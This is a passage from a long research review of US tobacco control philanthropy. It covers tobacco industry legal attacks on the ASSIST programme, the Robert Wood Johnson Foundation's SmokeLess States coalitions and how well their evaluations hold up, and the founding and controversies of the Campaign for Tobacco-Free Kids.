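The industry then searched the documents for anything that looked like lobbying. Its advisers knew that most of what it found would not stand up in court. The consultants Hays, Hays & Wilson warned the Tobacco Institute that a federal claim in Washington State might be hard to sustain, and suggested exploiting the weaker cases politically. Bob Kahn, a public relations consultant preparing press material for a complaint there in 1995, wrote to the institute, "My intent is to suggest abuse without actually claiming it."

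A Seattle-area tobacconist filed that 425-page complaint, and the Tobacco Institute paid the legal fees. The state's Public Disclosure Commission did not finish with it until December 1999. By then the health department had admitted that it inadvertently failed to report the funding of four programmes, and it paid a $2,500 penalty.

In Minnesota a grocers' association complained to the state's Ethical Practices Board in October 1995. The board dismissed the complaints against 15 of 16 groups and found only that the other had failed to disclose $40 spent on an alert asking people to contact legislators. But the accusation had already done some damage. In November Briant told his clients that the health department had put the whole ASSIST project on hold and had not paid that year's grants. He had an interest in reporting success, though he said the assistant health commissioner had told him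 this directly.

Congress prompted the inspector general of the federal health department to review eight ASSIST activities. The inspector general reported in 1997 that six had broken no lobbying law and one was still under review. The eighth was a New Jersey advertisement about smoking in casinos, which had cost $1,470. The National Cancer Institute's auditors later decided that this expense had been appropriate too.

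In 1998, New York campaigners used released industry documents to file a complaint of their own. The Tobacco Institute admitted that it had not reported $443,072 it spent on lobbying in the state in 1995, when it was seeking a preemption law.

Some of the industry's legal threats had substance. In 1994, Preston, a Minnesota town of 1,500 people, passed an ordinance restricting cigarette advertising inside shops. A shop owner sued with financial help from R.J. Reynolds, and the court overturned the ordinance because federal law preempted it. Stillwater, another Minnesota city, then dropped a similar plan.

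The industry wanted to defeat ASSIST outright, but it also looked for ways to limit how the programme's money was spent. Bob McAdam, an executive of the Tobacco Institute, recommended restricting the money to anti-smoking lessons in schools, and R.J. Reynolds executives suggested giving priority to programmes for young people and pregnant women. The industry's strategists evidently thought that anti-smoking money would do them the least harm in schools. RWJF's trustees had also begun with young people, for their own reasons.

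### Colorado, and a letter to RWJF

The fiercest fight was in Colorado, where campaigners tried to raise the cigarette tax from 20 to 70 cents a pack through a November 1994 ballot measure. Two groups led the effort. The Coalition for a Tobacco-Free Colorado was a public charity, and the Fair Share for Health Committee was a 501(c)(4) group that could lobby freely. Walter "Snip" Young, who ran ASSIST in the state, belonged to the coalition and had chaired a committee that planned a community meeting about the tax.

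The coalition kept its files in the health department's offices and moved them out after receiving a request for them. The Tobacco Institute's local lawyers sued for the files and won because state employees had had access to them. The files included an application to RWJF for a SmokeLess States grant. The coalition wanted to run a public education campaign about tobacco in the autumn of 1994, when voters would be considering the tax.

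In July 1994 Covington & Burling, a Washington law firm, wrote to the RWJF staff member who ran the competition. The firm complained that the timing was "no coincidence" and said the campaign could have "adverse tax consequences for the foundation". A few days later a Colorado lawyer warned the state's main media outlets and advertising firms that they might not recover money they spent on advertisements for the coalition or RWJF. He also threatened to report the coalition and RWJF to the IRS.

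The legal argument was weak. Timing alone does not generally turn public education into lobbying, and that same autumn the California Wellness Foundation was paying for advertisements that named a ballot measure. The letter was still a shrewd tactic, because RWJF's trustees had worried from the start about a fight with a powerful industry. The case also shows that although freedom of information laws do not cover a private foundation's own files, they can cover a copy of an application that its grantee has left in a government office. SmokeLess States put groups outside government in charge, which offered some protection as long as they kept their papers out of government offices.

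RWJF came up again in January 1995, when the consultant Ted Trimpa reviewed seven ASSIST states for the Tobacco Institute. He noted that Robert Jaffe, who led Washington's anti-smoking coalition, was also a principal investigator for RWJF. Trimpa thought that Jaffe's several roles might offer "exploitable self-dealing/misuse of funds opportunities". These episodes suggest that the industry watched RWJF's grantees for the same kinds of grounds for complaint it sought in ASSIST. But most of the formal complaints concerned public money, which state ethics boards, auditors and Congress could all look into. The obvious threat against a foundation was a complaint to the IRS.

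A group called the American Constitutional Law Foundation filed a complaint against Young with Colorado's secretary of state and sued him in federal court. The Tobacco Institute's budget papers show that it paid the group $60,000 in 1995. The federal courts dismissed the lawsuit twice. According to a Tobacco Institute document, a judge in the state case found the health department guilty of using public funds to promote the tax measure. But Young wrote that the secretary of state had exonerated him and the department except for three minor violations, such as mentioning the measure in a newsletter.

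Young is not a neutral witness. The National Cancer Institute (2020) warns in the preface that people who took part in ASSIST wrote nearly all of its history, except for White and Bero's study of the documents. But the violations Young lists are specific and small, and they do not sound much larger in the industry's own version.

Voters rejected the tax by about 60 percent to 40, although 72 percent had supported a 50-cent increase in the spring of 1993. Young partly blamed the legal fight, because it shifted the public debate from smoking to the conduct of government. The industry had also spent more than $5 million to defeat the measure, mostly on television and radio advertising, and that alone could explain much of the drop in support.

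### Did the attacks deter anyone?

Bialous, Fox and Glantz (2001), in *Tobacco industry allegations of "illegal lobbying" and state tobacco control*, interviewed the ASSIST project managers in all 17 states. They found that four states had faced formal complaints of illegal lobbying, which temporarily chilled policy work there. Managers in 11 states reported some self-censorship. At least seven of those 11 states had never faced a complaint, so the accusations seem to have deterred people well beyond the states where complaints were filed.

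Some of the industry's own records also contain evidence that grantees were holding back. In 1995 McAdam reported that the coalition in Washington State had decided to avoid direct contact with legislators during the session, though it still talked about influencing local ordinances. Briant found that Minnesota groups were approaching fewer towns than their grants required, and thought the document requests might be one reason.

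The figure of 11 states is hard to interpret. Managers were describing their own caution, and Congress tightened the rules in those years, so some of what they called self-censorship may have been compliance with the law. One of the researchers, Stanton Glantz, had also been a target of the industry. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe a decade of industry efforts to silence him through lawsuits, advertising and attempts to have Congress cut off his National Cancer Institute funding. Still, the industry's memos match the interviews closely enough that the most likely explanation is deliberate intimidation that had some success.

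The attacks had less effect as states learned to expect them. When a request for every ASSIST document reached Maine in November 1996, the health department invited television crews to film its staff searching through boxes. One local paper asked in a headline whether the request was an attempt to stall legislation. A lawyer later sent the state's attorney general a list of alleged violations, and an assistant attorney general replied within a month that there was no evidence of any.

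Nobody has measured how many laws were delayed or abandoned because of these attacks. The National Cancer Institute's evaluators had planned to build an index of the industry's opposition and compare it with their index of each state's tobacco control effort. Fox, Bialous and colleagues, in *Evaluating Tobacco Industry Tactics as a Counterforce to ASSIST*, asked 34 experts to list the industry's tactics and sorted the answers into eight groups, but they never found data good enough to measure the tactics state by state. The evaluation of ASSIST therefore could not distinguish a weak programme from one that had faced stronger opposition.

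## What did SmokeLess States pay coalitions to do, and did it work?

RWJF put more money into SmokeLess States than into any other tobacco programme it ran. From 1993 to 2004, the foundation paid statewide coalitions of health groups to campaign for stronger tobacco policies. Its staff wanted grantees that the tobacco industry would find hard to influence. Many of the coalitions were based in a health charity, such as the American Lung Association. The American Medical Association ran the programme's national office.

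### From 19 states to nearly all of them

The trustees authorised the first $10 million in 1993, the year President Clinton proposed to overhaul American health insurance. They wanted fewer children to start smoking, more smokers to quit, and the public to see tobacco as an important part of any health care reform.

The first grants, in 1994, went to coalitions in 19 states. Most of those states were getting nothing from the National Cancer Institute or the American Cancer Society, the partners in ASSIST. Some coalitions received four years of funding to carry out a plan, and others received two years of funding to build an organisation first. Tucson, Arizona, got a separate project for young people. RWJF expanded the programme in 1996 and again in 2000. At its height it supported coalitions in 42 states. By the time it closed in June 2004, it had funded 48 statewide coalitions, one in the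 District of Columbia and the one in Tucson.

RWJF's publications give different figures for the program's cost. A 2005 results report, which Open Philanthropy quotes at length, says the trustees authorised about $88 million. *The SmokeLess States Program* (Gerlach and Larkin 2005), a chapter in the foundation's yearly anthology, puts the amount authorised since 1992 at $99 million. The retrospective that RWJF commissioned in 2009 gives $104 million. The larger totals may include the national office and the evaluations as well as the grants to coalitions, but none of these publications explains the difference.

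The choice of total matters little for judging the programme, because even $104 million, spread over 50 coalitions and 11 years, comes to about $190,000 per coalition per year. ASSIST paid each of its states an average of about $1.2 million a year. In most states, the RWJF grant would have covered a small staff and an office, and the campaigns also needed money from other sources.

### The change of 2000

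At first the coalitions taught schoolchildren about smoking, helped smokers quit and pressed for new policies. In 1996 the board told them to concentrate on state and local legislation, and RWJF began to require concrete plans for getting it passed. In 2000 RWJF stopped paying for anything else. That July the programme's subtitle changed from "Statewide Tobacco Prevention and Control Initiative" to "National Tobacco Policy Initiative".

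The national office set out the new terms in a conference abstract, *SmokeLess States*. Coalitions could apply for money to pursue three policies: higher excise taxes, clean indoor air laws, and health insurance coverage of treatment to quit smoking, including under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. RWJF made up to $44 million available. Coalitions with a developed plan competed for grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million for up to three years, and weaker ones could ask for up to $200,000 for a year of preparation. Winners could later compete for a further $8 million from a Special Opportunities Fund.

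The list did not include laws to keep cigarettes away from minors, although the trustees had first focused on young people. Chaloupka and Grossman had found that such laws did little to reduce teenage smoking, which may partly explain the omission.

Because the grants could not pay for lobbying, RWJF first encouraged and then required its grantees to find matching funds that could. Gerlach and Larkin name three big health charities as the main source: the American Lung Association, the American Cancer Society and the American Heart Association. The matching funds make it harder to judge what the grants achieved. The results report says that campaigns "underwritten by their matching funds" led to the new laws, so by RWJF's own account other donors paid for the last and most political stage. RWJF deserves credit for that money too if the charities would otherwise have spent it on something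 else, but the grants achieved less than it seems if the charities would have funded the same campaigns anyway.

### Ten years in Kentucky

Kentucky was one of the hardest states for such a campaign. Tobacco supplied 23 percent of the state's agricultural revenue. The cigarette tax had stood at 3 cents a pack for decades, the second lowest in the nation, according to *Persistent disparities in smoking among rural Appalachians*. When state health officials surveyed the country at the end of 1989, Kentucky was one of only four states without a statewide coalition on tobacco. In 1994 a coalition called Kentucky ACTION won a SmokeLess States grant.

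Some of its early work sought smoke-free policies for individual buildings rather than legislation. In 1996 it was fighting for such a policy at Rupp Arena, the University of Kentucky's basketball venue. It also used the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which protect disabled people's access to public places, to persuade the managers of the Kentucky Center for the Arts and of Freedom Hall, at the state fairgrounds, to ban smoking indoors. This was a sensible way to begin in a state whose legislators had good reason to protect tobacco, and it fit the terms of the grant because it was not lobbying.

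The politics then shifted for reasons that had little to do with RWJF. *Good Start Out of the Gate*, a history of tobacco policymaking in Kentucky, describes how the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement made the state's tobacco farmers more willing to work with health advocates. In *Tobacco Control Policies in Tobacco Growing States*, Fallin and Glantz found that growers and the hospitality trade across the region had ended their old alliance with the cigarette companies. Kentucky finally raised its cigarette tax to 30 cents in 2005.

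It is unclear how much of that 27-cent rise was due to the grant. Fallin and Glantz credit the long-lasting coalitions that grew out of two National Cancer Institute projects, ASSIST and an earlier community trial called COMMIT. That explanation fits the Carolinas and Virginia better than Kentucky, which was not an ASSIST state and got its federal money through the CDC's smaller IMPACT programme. A grant probably makes more difference where there is no coalition than where there is already a strong one, so Kentucky is fairly good evidence that RWJF's money helped. But the farmers' change of attitude may have mattered more, and the new tax was still low. In 2011 Kentucky had the highest rate of tobacco use among young people in the country, 24.1 percent against a national average of 19.5 percent.

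Timing also makes a count of laws a crude measure of what the program achieved. SmokeLess States closed in June 2004, so its list of results excludes a tax rise in 2005, even though the coalition had spent ten years preparing for it.

### The results that RWJF reported

According to the results report, 35 states with SmokeLess States coalitions raised their cigarette taxes by an average of 51.3 cents a pack, five by $1 or more. In 2000, RWJF set a goal of doubling combined state and federal tobacco taxes by 2005, and it reported reaching the goal by 2003. Ten states passed clean indoor air legislation, and 13 had new ordinances on young people's access to tobacco. Eight coalitions defeated or blocked preemption bills, and four states repealed their preemption laws in whole or in part.

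RWJF also cited early successes in Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, which were among the first states to receive grants. By 1997 their cigarette taxes had risen to $1, 80 cents and 82.5 cents a pack, among the highest in the country.

Some entries on the list are weaker evidence of the programme's success than they seem. The report names seven states that banned smoking in all workplaces, including restaurants and bars: California, Connecticut, Delaware, Maine, Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island. But *Stuck in Neutral*, a CDC study of state tobacco laws, did not count California's law as comprehensive until new provisions took effect in June 2016. Perhaps for that reason, Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, credits the programme with only six such laws. Maine, Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island also had ASSIST contracts for most of the 1990s, and California had run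 its own programme on tobacco tax money since 1989, which leaves Connecticut and Delaware as the only two states with neither.

Massachusetts appears twice among the successes. According to Bornemeier's history, the SmokeLess States coalition's work there led to a cigarette tax of $1.51 "a carton", which must mean a pack. But the state also had an ASSIST contract and a large state programme that voters had approved in 1992, so any of the three could have led to the tax.

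Bornemeier also credits the Montana coalition with contributing to a clean air ordinance in Helena in 2002 and helping to raise the state's tax from 18 to 70 cents. He writes that a coalition in West Virginia trained teenagers to campaign among their peers and funded local chapters, and that more than 80 percent of counties later adopted clean indoor air ordinances. Open Philanthropy's reviewer accepted that the Montana coalition might have helped but found no evidence of how much it contributed or what would have happened without it. Most of the other successes listed also lack such evidence.

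Blocking the eight preemption bills counts for much only if they were likely to pass, since most bills in a state legislature die whether or not anyone campaigns against them. Still, a small permanent coalition may have been most useful against such bills, because the industry could introduce one in any session and somebody had to notice it in time.

The tax rises need to be compared with what states were doing anyway, since legislators short of revenue have their own reasons to tax cigarettes. Between 2000 and 2009, 46 states and the District of Columbia raised their cigarette taxes, by 92 cents on average, according to CDC figures discussed in *CDC Report* (Myers, 2016), a statement from the president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The periods differ, but in a decade when nearly every state raised its tax, it is unsurprising that 35 of the 48 states with coalitions had done so by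 2004. *Stuck in Neutral* reports that increases took effect in 14 states and the District of Columbia in 2009 alone, five years after the programme ended.

The useful measure of a coalition is how much sooner or higher the tax rose because of it, which a tally of states cannot show. If a campaign brings a 50-cent increase forward by two years, the benefit is two years of a higher price, which can be well worth the cost of a small office.

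### Why the funded states were different

Almost every state had received a coalition grant by the end, so too few states without one remained to test the program by comparing the two groups. Researchers could still compare states by when they received their money or how much they got, but RWJF had not set the timing or the amounts at random.

The first round of SmokeLess States grants went mostly to states without money from ASSIST, a larger federal programme with similar aims. A researcher comparing states with and without SmokeLess States grants in 1996 would therefore have been comparing many of the coalitions with ASSIST. Both programmes could have worked well without the comparison showing any difference.

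After 2000 the bias probably ran the other way. RWJF awarded the grants by competition, set their size according to each project's scope, complexity and potential impact, and required applicants to find matching funds. Suppose one state has rich health charities and a governor who wants a tobacco tax to balance the budget, while another has neither. The first state's coalition can promise a quick victory and raise the matching funds easily, so it wins $1.5 million, and the second state's coalition gets a year's planning money. When the first state raises its tax, the large grant looks effective, although the governor might have signed the same bill without it.

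A statistician can adjust for some of these differences, such as income, past smoking rates or the importance of tobacco farming. Adjusting for a governor's intentions or the skill of a coalition's director is much harder, and grantmakers try to judge these when choosing whom to fund.

ASSIST offers the closest comparison, because its evaluators did compare the 17 funded states with the other 33 and the District of Columbia. According to Sparks's description of the results, which Frances Stillman and colleagues published in 2003, the share of adults who smoked fell by 0.63 percentage points more in the ASSIST states, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Cigarette consumption per person did not differ significantly, although an interim analysis had found it about 7 percent lower in the ASSIST states by 1996.

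That small difference may understate what ASSIST did, because the comparison states also had tobacco control funding. Many had SmokeLess States grants, and nearly all the rest had money from the CDC or, in California's case, from the state's own tobacco tax. In effect, each programme's control group included states funded by the other. The National Cancer Institute describes its own evaluation as an account of how hard it is to judge a programme influenced by many outside forces.

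Stillman's team found a clearer pattern when they compared states by policy instead of by funding source. States that strengthened their tobacco policies more had lower consumption. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on the team's policy index was associated with 0.57 fewer packs per person per month, and most of that difference came from price. This supports RWJF's choice of policies in 2000, especially taxes, but doesn't show whether the coalitions got the policies passed.

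Other research has the same gap. *State tobacco control expenditures and tax paid cigarette sales*, a later study, notes that many single-state evaluations used simple trends and did not control for other causes, but national studies that did control for them still found that state programmes reduced smoking. These studies measured whole programmes, including advertising and help for quitters. Tauras and colleagues had linked state spending to lower consumption, but they had no data to show which parts of the programmes were responsible.

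### The Illinois evaluation

In 2001 RWJF paid Chaloupka's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago to evaluate SmokeLess States directly. Tworek, Sandoval and Chaloupka (2010), in *Tracking Tobacco Legislation*, explain that the project concentrated on "upstream" outcomes, which should change before smoking does. A coalition was expected to get stories into the newspapers, the stories and its own advocacy to move legislators, and the resulting laws to reduce smoking. Evidence for each of these links would make a better case for the program than a list of victories.

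The evaluation had three parts, which different teams presented at the 2006 APHA session *Evaluating SmokeLess States to Promote Evidence-Based Policy and Practice*. Catherine Siebel and Katherine Clegg Smith studied newspaper coverage of tobacco policy in 2002 and 2003. Carol Schmitt, with Stillman and others, worked on an index of the strength of each state's tobacco control effort, a measure the ASSIST evaluators had also used. Cindy Tworek's team tracked state legislation.

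For the third part, the researchers had to code the bills, that is, sort them into fixed categories so that a computer could compare them across states and years. Coding can show activity that a count of new laws misses, such as a bill that got a hearing and then failed, and can separate a strict smoking ban from one full of exemptions. These differences matter for judging a coalition because a campaign may need several sessions to pass a law and may have to accept a weak one.

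RWJF's summary of the findings, quoted by Open Philanthropy, is uniformly favourable. States where SmokeLess States supported coalitions had more legislative activity on tobacco, especially on taxes and clean indoor air, and enacted more policies. They had stronger clean air laws and higher excise taxes, and their cigarette consumption fell. They also scored higher on the strength index, including its measures of resources, capacity, media advocacy and policy advocacy.

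A grant is itself a resource, and paying people to do policy advocacy almost automatically raises a state's score for it. The results on resources and advocacy therefore confirm that the coalitions did the work RWJF paid for, but they are little evidence of its effect. The findings on laws, taxes and consumption matter more, but they are associations, open to the same doubts about how RWJF chose its grantees. As the reviewer complained, the summary did not explain how Chaloupka had reached them. It also did not give the size of the effects.

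RWJF also commissioned the evaluation late, seven years after the first grants, when many states had already raised their taxes and most coalitions had been at work for some time. The newspaper study covers only two years near the end, so it could not show what coverage was like before the grants began. Chaloupka was well qualified to lead the work, but he was a long-standing grantee who had briefed the coalitions himself. The coalitions probably helped, since every finding points the same way, but nobody knows by how much.

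Sparks argues that the case for the coalitions rests, for now, on the number of laws that passed, because legislators do not toughen tobacco policy unless active citizens demand it. Most people in the field shared that assumption. It seems right for smoking bans in bars but is less secure for taxes, which also raise revenue. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's retrospective, *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011), was more cautious about how much credit the foundation deserved. Its evaluators decided they could not divide it among the leading funders and advocates, and examined what the groups had achieved together.

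### One city, without a control group

The Tucson project, Full Court Press, was easier to measure because it covered one city and had a specific target, a 10 percent fall in youth smoking. Between 1996 and 2001 it tried to make smoking less acceptable to young people through schools, community groups, workplaces, local rules and the press.

Smoking fell much further than that. Among students in the seventh and eighth grades (about 12 to 14 years old), the share who smoked dropped from 20 percent in 1996 to 13.1 percent in 2000. It fell from 24.3 to 17 percent in the ninth and tenth grades, and from 28.6 to 20.8 percent in the last two years of high school. The evaluators estimated that more than 1,000 high school students had quit or never started because of the project, at a cost of $3,789 each in 2000 dollars. They compared this with $4,270 for each smoker who quits when doctors follow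 the national guideline on treatment. But Tucson's project cost more per year of life gained, at $3,942 against $2,923 for the guideline.

The evaluators had no similar city to use as a control, so they tried to allow for cigarette prices, social changes and Arizona's statewide programme, which a 1994 tax initiative had funded. They admitted that they could not be certain the project alone had caused the decline and had to rely on "well-reasoned assumptions". If just one in eight of the students they credited the project with keeping off cigarettes would have stayed off them anyway, the cost per student would rise above the guideline's $4,270.

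COMMIT, the National Cancer Institute's earlier trial, shows how a missing control group can mislead. It randomly chose one community from each of 11 pairs for a four-year campaign to help smokers quit. Smoking fell by 3.5 percentage points in the communities with the campaign, which would have looked like a success if the trial had not also measured a fall of 3.2 points in the communities without it.

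## Why did a foundation create the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids?

By 1995 RWJF was paying for policy research and for coalitions in 19 states, but the campaign against smoking still had no strong national centre. The cigarette companies had the Tobacco Institute in Washington to speak and lobby for them and to plan their fights in the states. The big health charities had plenty of other work, and the groups that worked only on tobacco were tiny. Joe Marx, a spokesman for RWJF, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* (2005) that "we were like Afghan rebels shooting darts at Russian tanks" and that the movement had lacked a well-financed central source of communications, advocacy and policy research.

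RWJF started a new group instead of funding an existing one, probably because all the charities could join it without any of them having to follow another. In January 1996 it authorised $20 million for the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, which later became the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. The RWJF histories that Open Philanthropy quotes list four goals for the center: to develop a national strategy against youth smoking, to answer the industry in the media, to give technical help to state and local groups, and to bring more national organisations into the work.

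### The grants and the first leaders

RWJF and the American Cancer Society announced the new centre together that February. *Center To Target Tobacco Use by Youths* (Lawton, 1996) reported that RWJF promised at least $20 million over five years and the cancer society up to $10 million. The American Heart Association, the American Medical Association, the Henry Ford Health System and several foundations also promised support.

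The first president was William Novelli, who had run the public relations firm Porter/Novelli. He told Lawton that the centre would concentrate on changing the social and policy environment and would not pay for community projects to prevent smoking. It planned to keep a national database of activists, lobby in Washington and the states, and send money and technical help wherever the industry was pushing a state bill. Matthew Myers, a lawyer and veteran anti-smoking advocate, became executive vice-president. He succeeded Novelli as president in 2000 and stayed until 2023.

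The centre's first big cause was the FDA's August 1995 proposal to restrict the marketing and sale of cigarettes to minors. Its officials said RWJF had wanted such a centre before the FDA acted. The timing was still convenient, because appeals to an agency do not count as lobbying and RWJF could pay for them. William Corr, the Campaign's executive director in 2005, said the foundation's money supported every major part of the work except lobbying Congress and state legislatures. Other donors had to pay for that lobbying.

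RWJF had meant its first grant to last five years, but it renewed its support after three, with $50 million for April 1999 to March 2004. As of 2005, that was the largest grant it had made to a single organisation. In October 2004 the foundation announced a further $14 million over three years, which cut its annual support from $10 million to less than $5 million.

These three grants add up to $84 million, the figure in Philanthropy Roundtable's *Campaigning Against Tobacco*. Open Philanthropy's reviewer lists the same three grants but gives a total of $95 million. The extra $11 million equals what the cancer society and the heart association put in at the start, so the larger figure probably includes their money. If so, RWJF gave $84 million, about an eighth of its total spending on tobacco control.

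### What $15 million a year paid for

Around 2005 the Campaign had an annual budget of about $15 million, of which RWJF had been supplying $10 million. The other $5 million could have covered the $900,000 a year that a charity of that size may spend on lobbying under the fixed limit.

About a third of the budget went on advertising and getting research into the news. Roughly a quarter went on organising. The Campaign had identified 350,000 people online who cared about the issue, and state and local groups could call on them. It also ran a password-protected website called Smart Talk, where the 150 most active could exchange information. Policy research took about 15 percent. Myers said that when a state debated a tobacco tax of any size, his staff could tell advocates within an hour how many fewer children would start smoking, how much revenue the tax would raise and how it would affect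 Medicaid costs.

The prevention-spending study of early 2005 shows how the three kinds of work fitted together. At the Campaign's request, the economists recalculated the results for each state. On the day the journal published the study, the Campaign sent each state's version to local advocates, who took it to their newspapers and broadcasters. In New York the release got so much attention that a legislative committee asked Myers to present the findings in person. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that only a few scientists would have seen the study if RWJF had paid only for the research.

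He was exaggerating, but the arrangement made financial sense. A typical SmokeLess States grant would not have paid for an economist and a press office, whereas the Campaign could do the calculation once and send it to every state. But everyone then relied on the same national estimate, so any error in it also appeared in all fifty local versions.

The Campaign still works this way. When the federal government moved in 2025 to eliminate the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, the Campaign prepared fact sheets on what the cuts would mean in every state. It also prompted more than 85,000 emails from constituents to members of Congress, according to its *Annual Report* (2025).

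By 2005 the Campaign was no longer the biggest national organisation in the field. The American Legacy Foundation, funded by the 1998 settlement, had a budget of $160 million and could buy television time that the Campaign could not afford. But Legacy was strictly banned from lobbying. "Much of what they do, we can't do," its president, Cheryl Healton, said of the Campaign. Settlement money now paid for most of the outreach to teenagers, which left the Campaign the job of talking to legislators. That was closer to what RWJF had originally wanted.

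### Seventy telephone calls

RWJF hired the Lewin Group, which had also evaluated the foundation's research programmes, to find out how well the Campaign was doing. The evaluators decided to ask the people the Campaign was trying to influence. Counting laws would not have helped much, since the Campaign worked through other people and nearly every law had many sponsors.

Nancy Fishman of RWJF and Rick Harwood of the Lewin Group explained the method, but not the results, in a 2007 newsletter of the Harvard Family Research Project. The team held almost 70 telephone interviews with people in government, the media, research, and state and national advocacy. It chose interviewees on the advice of well-placed informants and deliberately included critics. Three outside specialists interviewed the federal policymakers and the state groups, and senior Lewin staff interviewed the rest. The interviewers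 asked how each person dealt with the Campaign and how it could improve, and they put some questions to every group to allow comparison.

Interviews like these are a good way to learn whether an organisation is useful to the people who deal with it. A reporter can say whether the Campaign returns calls before a deadline, and a state coalition can say whether the advice from Washington suits its legislature. If the critics all make the same complaint, the funder learns something it is unlikely to find in grant reports.

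The interviews are much weaker evidence of the Campaign's influence. The interviewees knew the conversation was about the Campaign, so they were bound to think of it. Asking legislators first where they get their information on tobacco, without naming anyone, would have been a harder test. Some state advocates also had RWJF grants and may have been reluctant to criticise another grantee. And a senator who says the Campaign's briefing was excellent might have voted the same way without it.

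In 2005 Joel London, a spokesman for the CDC's smoking office, said he knew of no proof that nonprofit groups had caused the recent fall in teenage smoking. But he thought the Campaign deserved some credit because the policies it promoted were known to work. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much credit the Campaign deserves.

### Who had sent Matthew Myers?

The Campaign was barely a year old when it got into the worst fight of its history. Mississippi sued the cigarette companies in May 1994 for the cost of treating poor patients with smoking-related illnesses, and 41 states had sued by the end of 1997. The companies began secret settlement talks with several state attorneys general. When the public found out in the summer of 1996, the tobacco control groups all condemned the talks, according to Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998).

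The parties then resumed negotiations, again in secret. On 3 April 1997 the heads of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds met attorneys general and trial lawyers at a hotel in Crystal City, Virginia. Myers also attended, officially as an adviser to the attorneys general. Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) says the negotiators had picked him as an honest broker who could represent public health. Open Philanthropy's reviewer found many accounts in which the White House used the centre as its representative.

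*Tobacco Settlement*, a column the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote during the talks, argued that the seat mattered so much because the White House had told the health groups that President Clinton would not approve a settlement without their consent. Anyone who seemed to speak for them therefore had something valuable to offer. Yet Myers had been planning strategy with these allies while meeting the companies without telling them. He denied representing the public health community. Nader replied that the other side would see him as its representative anyway, and that he could avoid being used only by leaving the talks.

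The Campaign defended itself on 16 April in *Statement*. Novelli and Myers (1997) wrote that Myers had taken part in the talks to make sure that the public health community's views were heard and that no deal weakened the FDA's authority. They had consulted the leaders of the cancer society, the heart and lung associations, the American Medical Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics. Any proposal would still have to go before the public health community, Congress and the public. Others who defended Myers argued that advocates couldn't stop the talks and that an experienced lawyer from their own side should be present.

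The two accounts are more compatible than they first seem. Nader complained partly that Myers would telephone the charities' chief executives to get them to overrule their own staff in Washington, and Novelli and Myers said they had consulted the charities' leaders. So the Campaign had some backing from the leaders of the national organisations, several of which had helped to found it, but it had not asked the local activists. The charities it consulted did not all agree with it. The American Lung Association was on the list of those consulted, but it became the only large national health charity to oppose outright any special legal protection for the industry.

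The deal that the attorneys general announced on 20 June would protect tobacco companies from lawsuits. In return, the companies would pay huge sums, limit their marketing and accept FDA regulation. Supporters pointed out that the industry had lost only one case in nearly 40 years of litigation, and that the deal would bring changes no court could order. Opponents thought the courts were finally turning against the companies, and they expected industry lobbyists to fill any federal law with loopholes. They also thought it wrong in principle to shield companies that had done so much harm.

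The movement split into two coalitions. The Campaign organised ENACT, whose members included the cancer society, the heart association and the American Medical Association. More than 350 groups, most of them state and local, joined Save Lives, Not Tobacco, which had very little money. Picketers outside the Campaign's office once handed out fliers with photographs of Myers and Novelli, "wanted for selling out the public's health". The picketers suggested that the Campaign expected to make millions from administering the settlement. This was false, and the Campaign pledged to take none of the money.

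Congress never passed the deal. Senator John McCain's bill kept a weaker form of legal protection by capping what the companies could have to pay at $6.5 billion a year, and it added $1.10 to the cigarette tax. The companies turned against the bill and spent $40 million on advertising. In June 1998 its supporters fell short of the 60 votes they needed to end debate in the Senate. Bloch and her co-authors write that tobacco control groups left the advertisements almost entirely unanswered because they could not afford to respond. RWJF and the cancer society had created the Campaign largely to answer the industry, but the companies spent more on this one bill than the two founders had pledged to the Campaign over five years.

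Michael Pertschuk wrote *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001) in defence of Myers. He blamed the movement's own leaders for dealing the bill its "killing blows", as Publishers Weekly quotes him. Stan Shatenstein, whose review of the book in *Tobacco Control* is also titled *Smoke in their eyes*, thought Pertschuk had avoided the central problem, that Myers had decided secretly and alone to attend the first meeting. Bloch and colleagues called the division harmful but ultimately blamed Congress. They were not neutral either, since Bloch helped run communications for Save Lives and Daynard had represented plaintiffs against the industry.

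Shatenstein's argument about the mandate is the stronger one. The movement had no elected body that could have formally given Myers a mandate, but he could have told his allies where he was going. RWJF's money had also made the Campaign unusually independent of its allies. A group funded by members' dues loses income when it angers its members, whereas local activists could picket the Campaign without being able to cut its budget.

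It is harder to say whether the deal was worth taking. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled their own cases between July 1997 and May 1998 without granting the companies legal protection. Minnesota also won limits on marketing and the release of millions of internal documents. The Master Settlement Agreement followed in November 1998. These settlements suggest the opponents were right about how much the states could win without giving up lawsuits. But none of them could give the FDA power over tobacco, which the agency did not get until 2009.

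### The 2009 law

The Campaign spent much of the following decade trying to persuade Congress to give the FDA that power. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 let the agency regulate how companies make, market and sell tobacco products, and required stronger warning labels. The Campaign's *Tobacco-Free Kids Announces Matthew Myers Is Stepping Down as President* (2023) claims that Myers and his team "led the push". RWJF's evaluators described the organisation more modestly, as a key adviser that built support for the bill.

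The Campaign plausibly played a large role in passing the FDA regulation bill. Bridgespan's *The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids* (2025) notes that several similar bills had failed before, and a cause that loses repeatedly needs paid staff to revive it. The Campaign also had an affiliated 501(c)(4) group, the Tobacco-Free Kids Action Fund, which could lobby more freely. But Philip Morris, unlike its main competitors, had also come to support FDA regulation. In October 2004 the Capitol Hill newspaper Roll Call reported that the company and the Campaign had each "broken ranks with their typical allies", according to SourceWatch's *The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids*. Support from Philip Morris, the biggest cigarette maker, may have helped the bill as much as anything the company's opponents did.

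RWJF can also claim part of the credit because it kept the Campaign going through most of those years. But its third grant ran out in 2007, so other donors paid for at least some of the final stage.

### New money

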